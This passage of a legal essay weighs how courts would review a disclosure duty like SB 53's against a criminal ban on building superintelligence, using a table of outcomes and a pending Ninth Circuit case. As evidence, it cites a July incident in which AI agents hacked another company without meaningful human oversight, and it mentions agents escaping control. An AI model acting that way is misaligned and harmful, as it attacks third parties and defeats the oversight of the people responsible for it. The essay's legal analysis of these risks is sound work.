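Suppose a government defends two laws with a record containing the 2023 statement, all four estimates, the experiments from the SB 53 analyses and well-documented incidents from 2026. One law is a disclosure duty like SB 53's. The other is a ban on developing superintelligence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

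SB 53, the disclosure law, has to address the harm it defines, and the record has evidence of at least one way that harm could occur. The law covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and in the July incident agents hacked another company. The government would still have to predict that damage could exceed $1 billion, but people have already caused cyberattacks on that scale. The four credences would add very little to the government's brief.

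The burden on speech is fairly small. A developer has to publish its own safety plan but does not have to endorse anyone's P(doom) or print a warning that AI could end humanity. The government could prove this with the kind of evidence that led the Court to uphold the cable rule in 1997. According to the Court, 94.5% of cable systems did not have to drop any programming to comply. California could similarly show how many developers already published safety plans before SB 53 and how much the law made them add.

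The connection between publication and safety is weaker, because a published plan doesn't stop an agent from escaping. The government would need to show that disclosure leads outsiders to find flaws, or that companies take more care when others can compare their promises with their conduct. The July incident helps the government somewhat, because outside experts could have criticized a published plan for monitoring agents beforehand.

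To defend the ban, the government would have to support a much longer chain of predictions: that someone could build superintelligence, that it would probably escape control, and that nothing short of a ban would be enough. The incidents are relevant to the second prediction, but only for today's agents. Irving assumes the first in his 50% estimate, and a court would want his reasons for the rest. The government would also have to explain what a US ban would achieve if developers abroad continued.

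The ban's breadth is also a problem. The bill covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, which could include harmless systems that help doctors or mathematicians. If development is speech, the ban burdens harmless speech too. Prison terms make this worse, because researchers who are unsure where the line is may abandon lawful work. The Supreme Court raised the same concern in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), when it struck down criminal penalties for indecent material online.

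But the ban may not face that test, because a court could classify training a model as conduct, whereas a law that makes a company publish something clearly regulates speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law targeted what the program did. A court might go further and hold that training a model is not expression. The ban would then need only a rational basis, and even a few personal probabilities from respected scientists would probably be enough. A developer could still argue that the definition is too vague for a criminal law.

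The harsher law could therefore face the easier First Amendment test. The table shows the likely result for the same record at each level of review.

| Level of review | Disclosure duty like SB 53's | Ban with prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Survives easily | Survives easily, unless the definition is too vague |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Probably survives: tests and incidents support the defined harm, and the burden is light | Doubtful: the harm is further from the evidence, and the ban covers harmless systems |
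| Strict scrutiny | Uncertain: confidential reports to a regulator might restrict speech less | Probably fails, unless the government can show that no narrower law would work |

The ban would be a federal law, so it could also benefit from the extra deference that courts give to predictions about national security.

### The pending case

The First Amendment case most likely to affect these results is the pending Ninth Circuit appeal over AB 2013 by Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, although AB 2013 is a training-data law, not a frontier AI law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws, including future ones. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the level of scrutiny is one of the questions before the court. If the judges chose strict scrutiny for compelled disclosures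 about AI, the skeptics' estimates would be much more useful to a company fighting SB 53.

In his decision, Bernal criticized xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer that asked a court to block SB 53 would need to show specifically what the law makes it publish and how publishing it would hurt the company. If the developer were SpaceXAI, it would also have to address the estimate by its founder, Musk, that AI has up to about a 20% chance of ending humanity.
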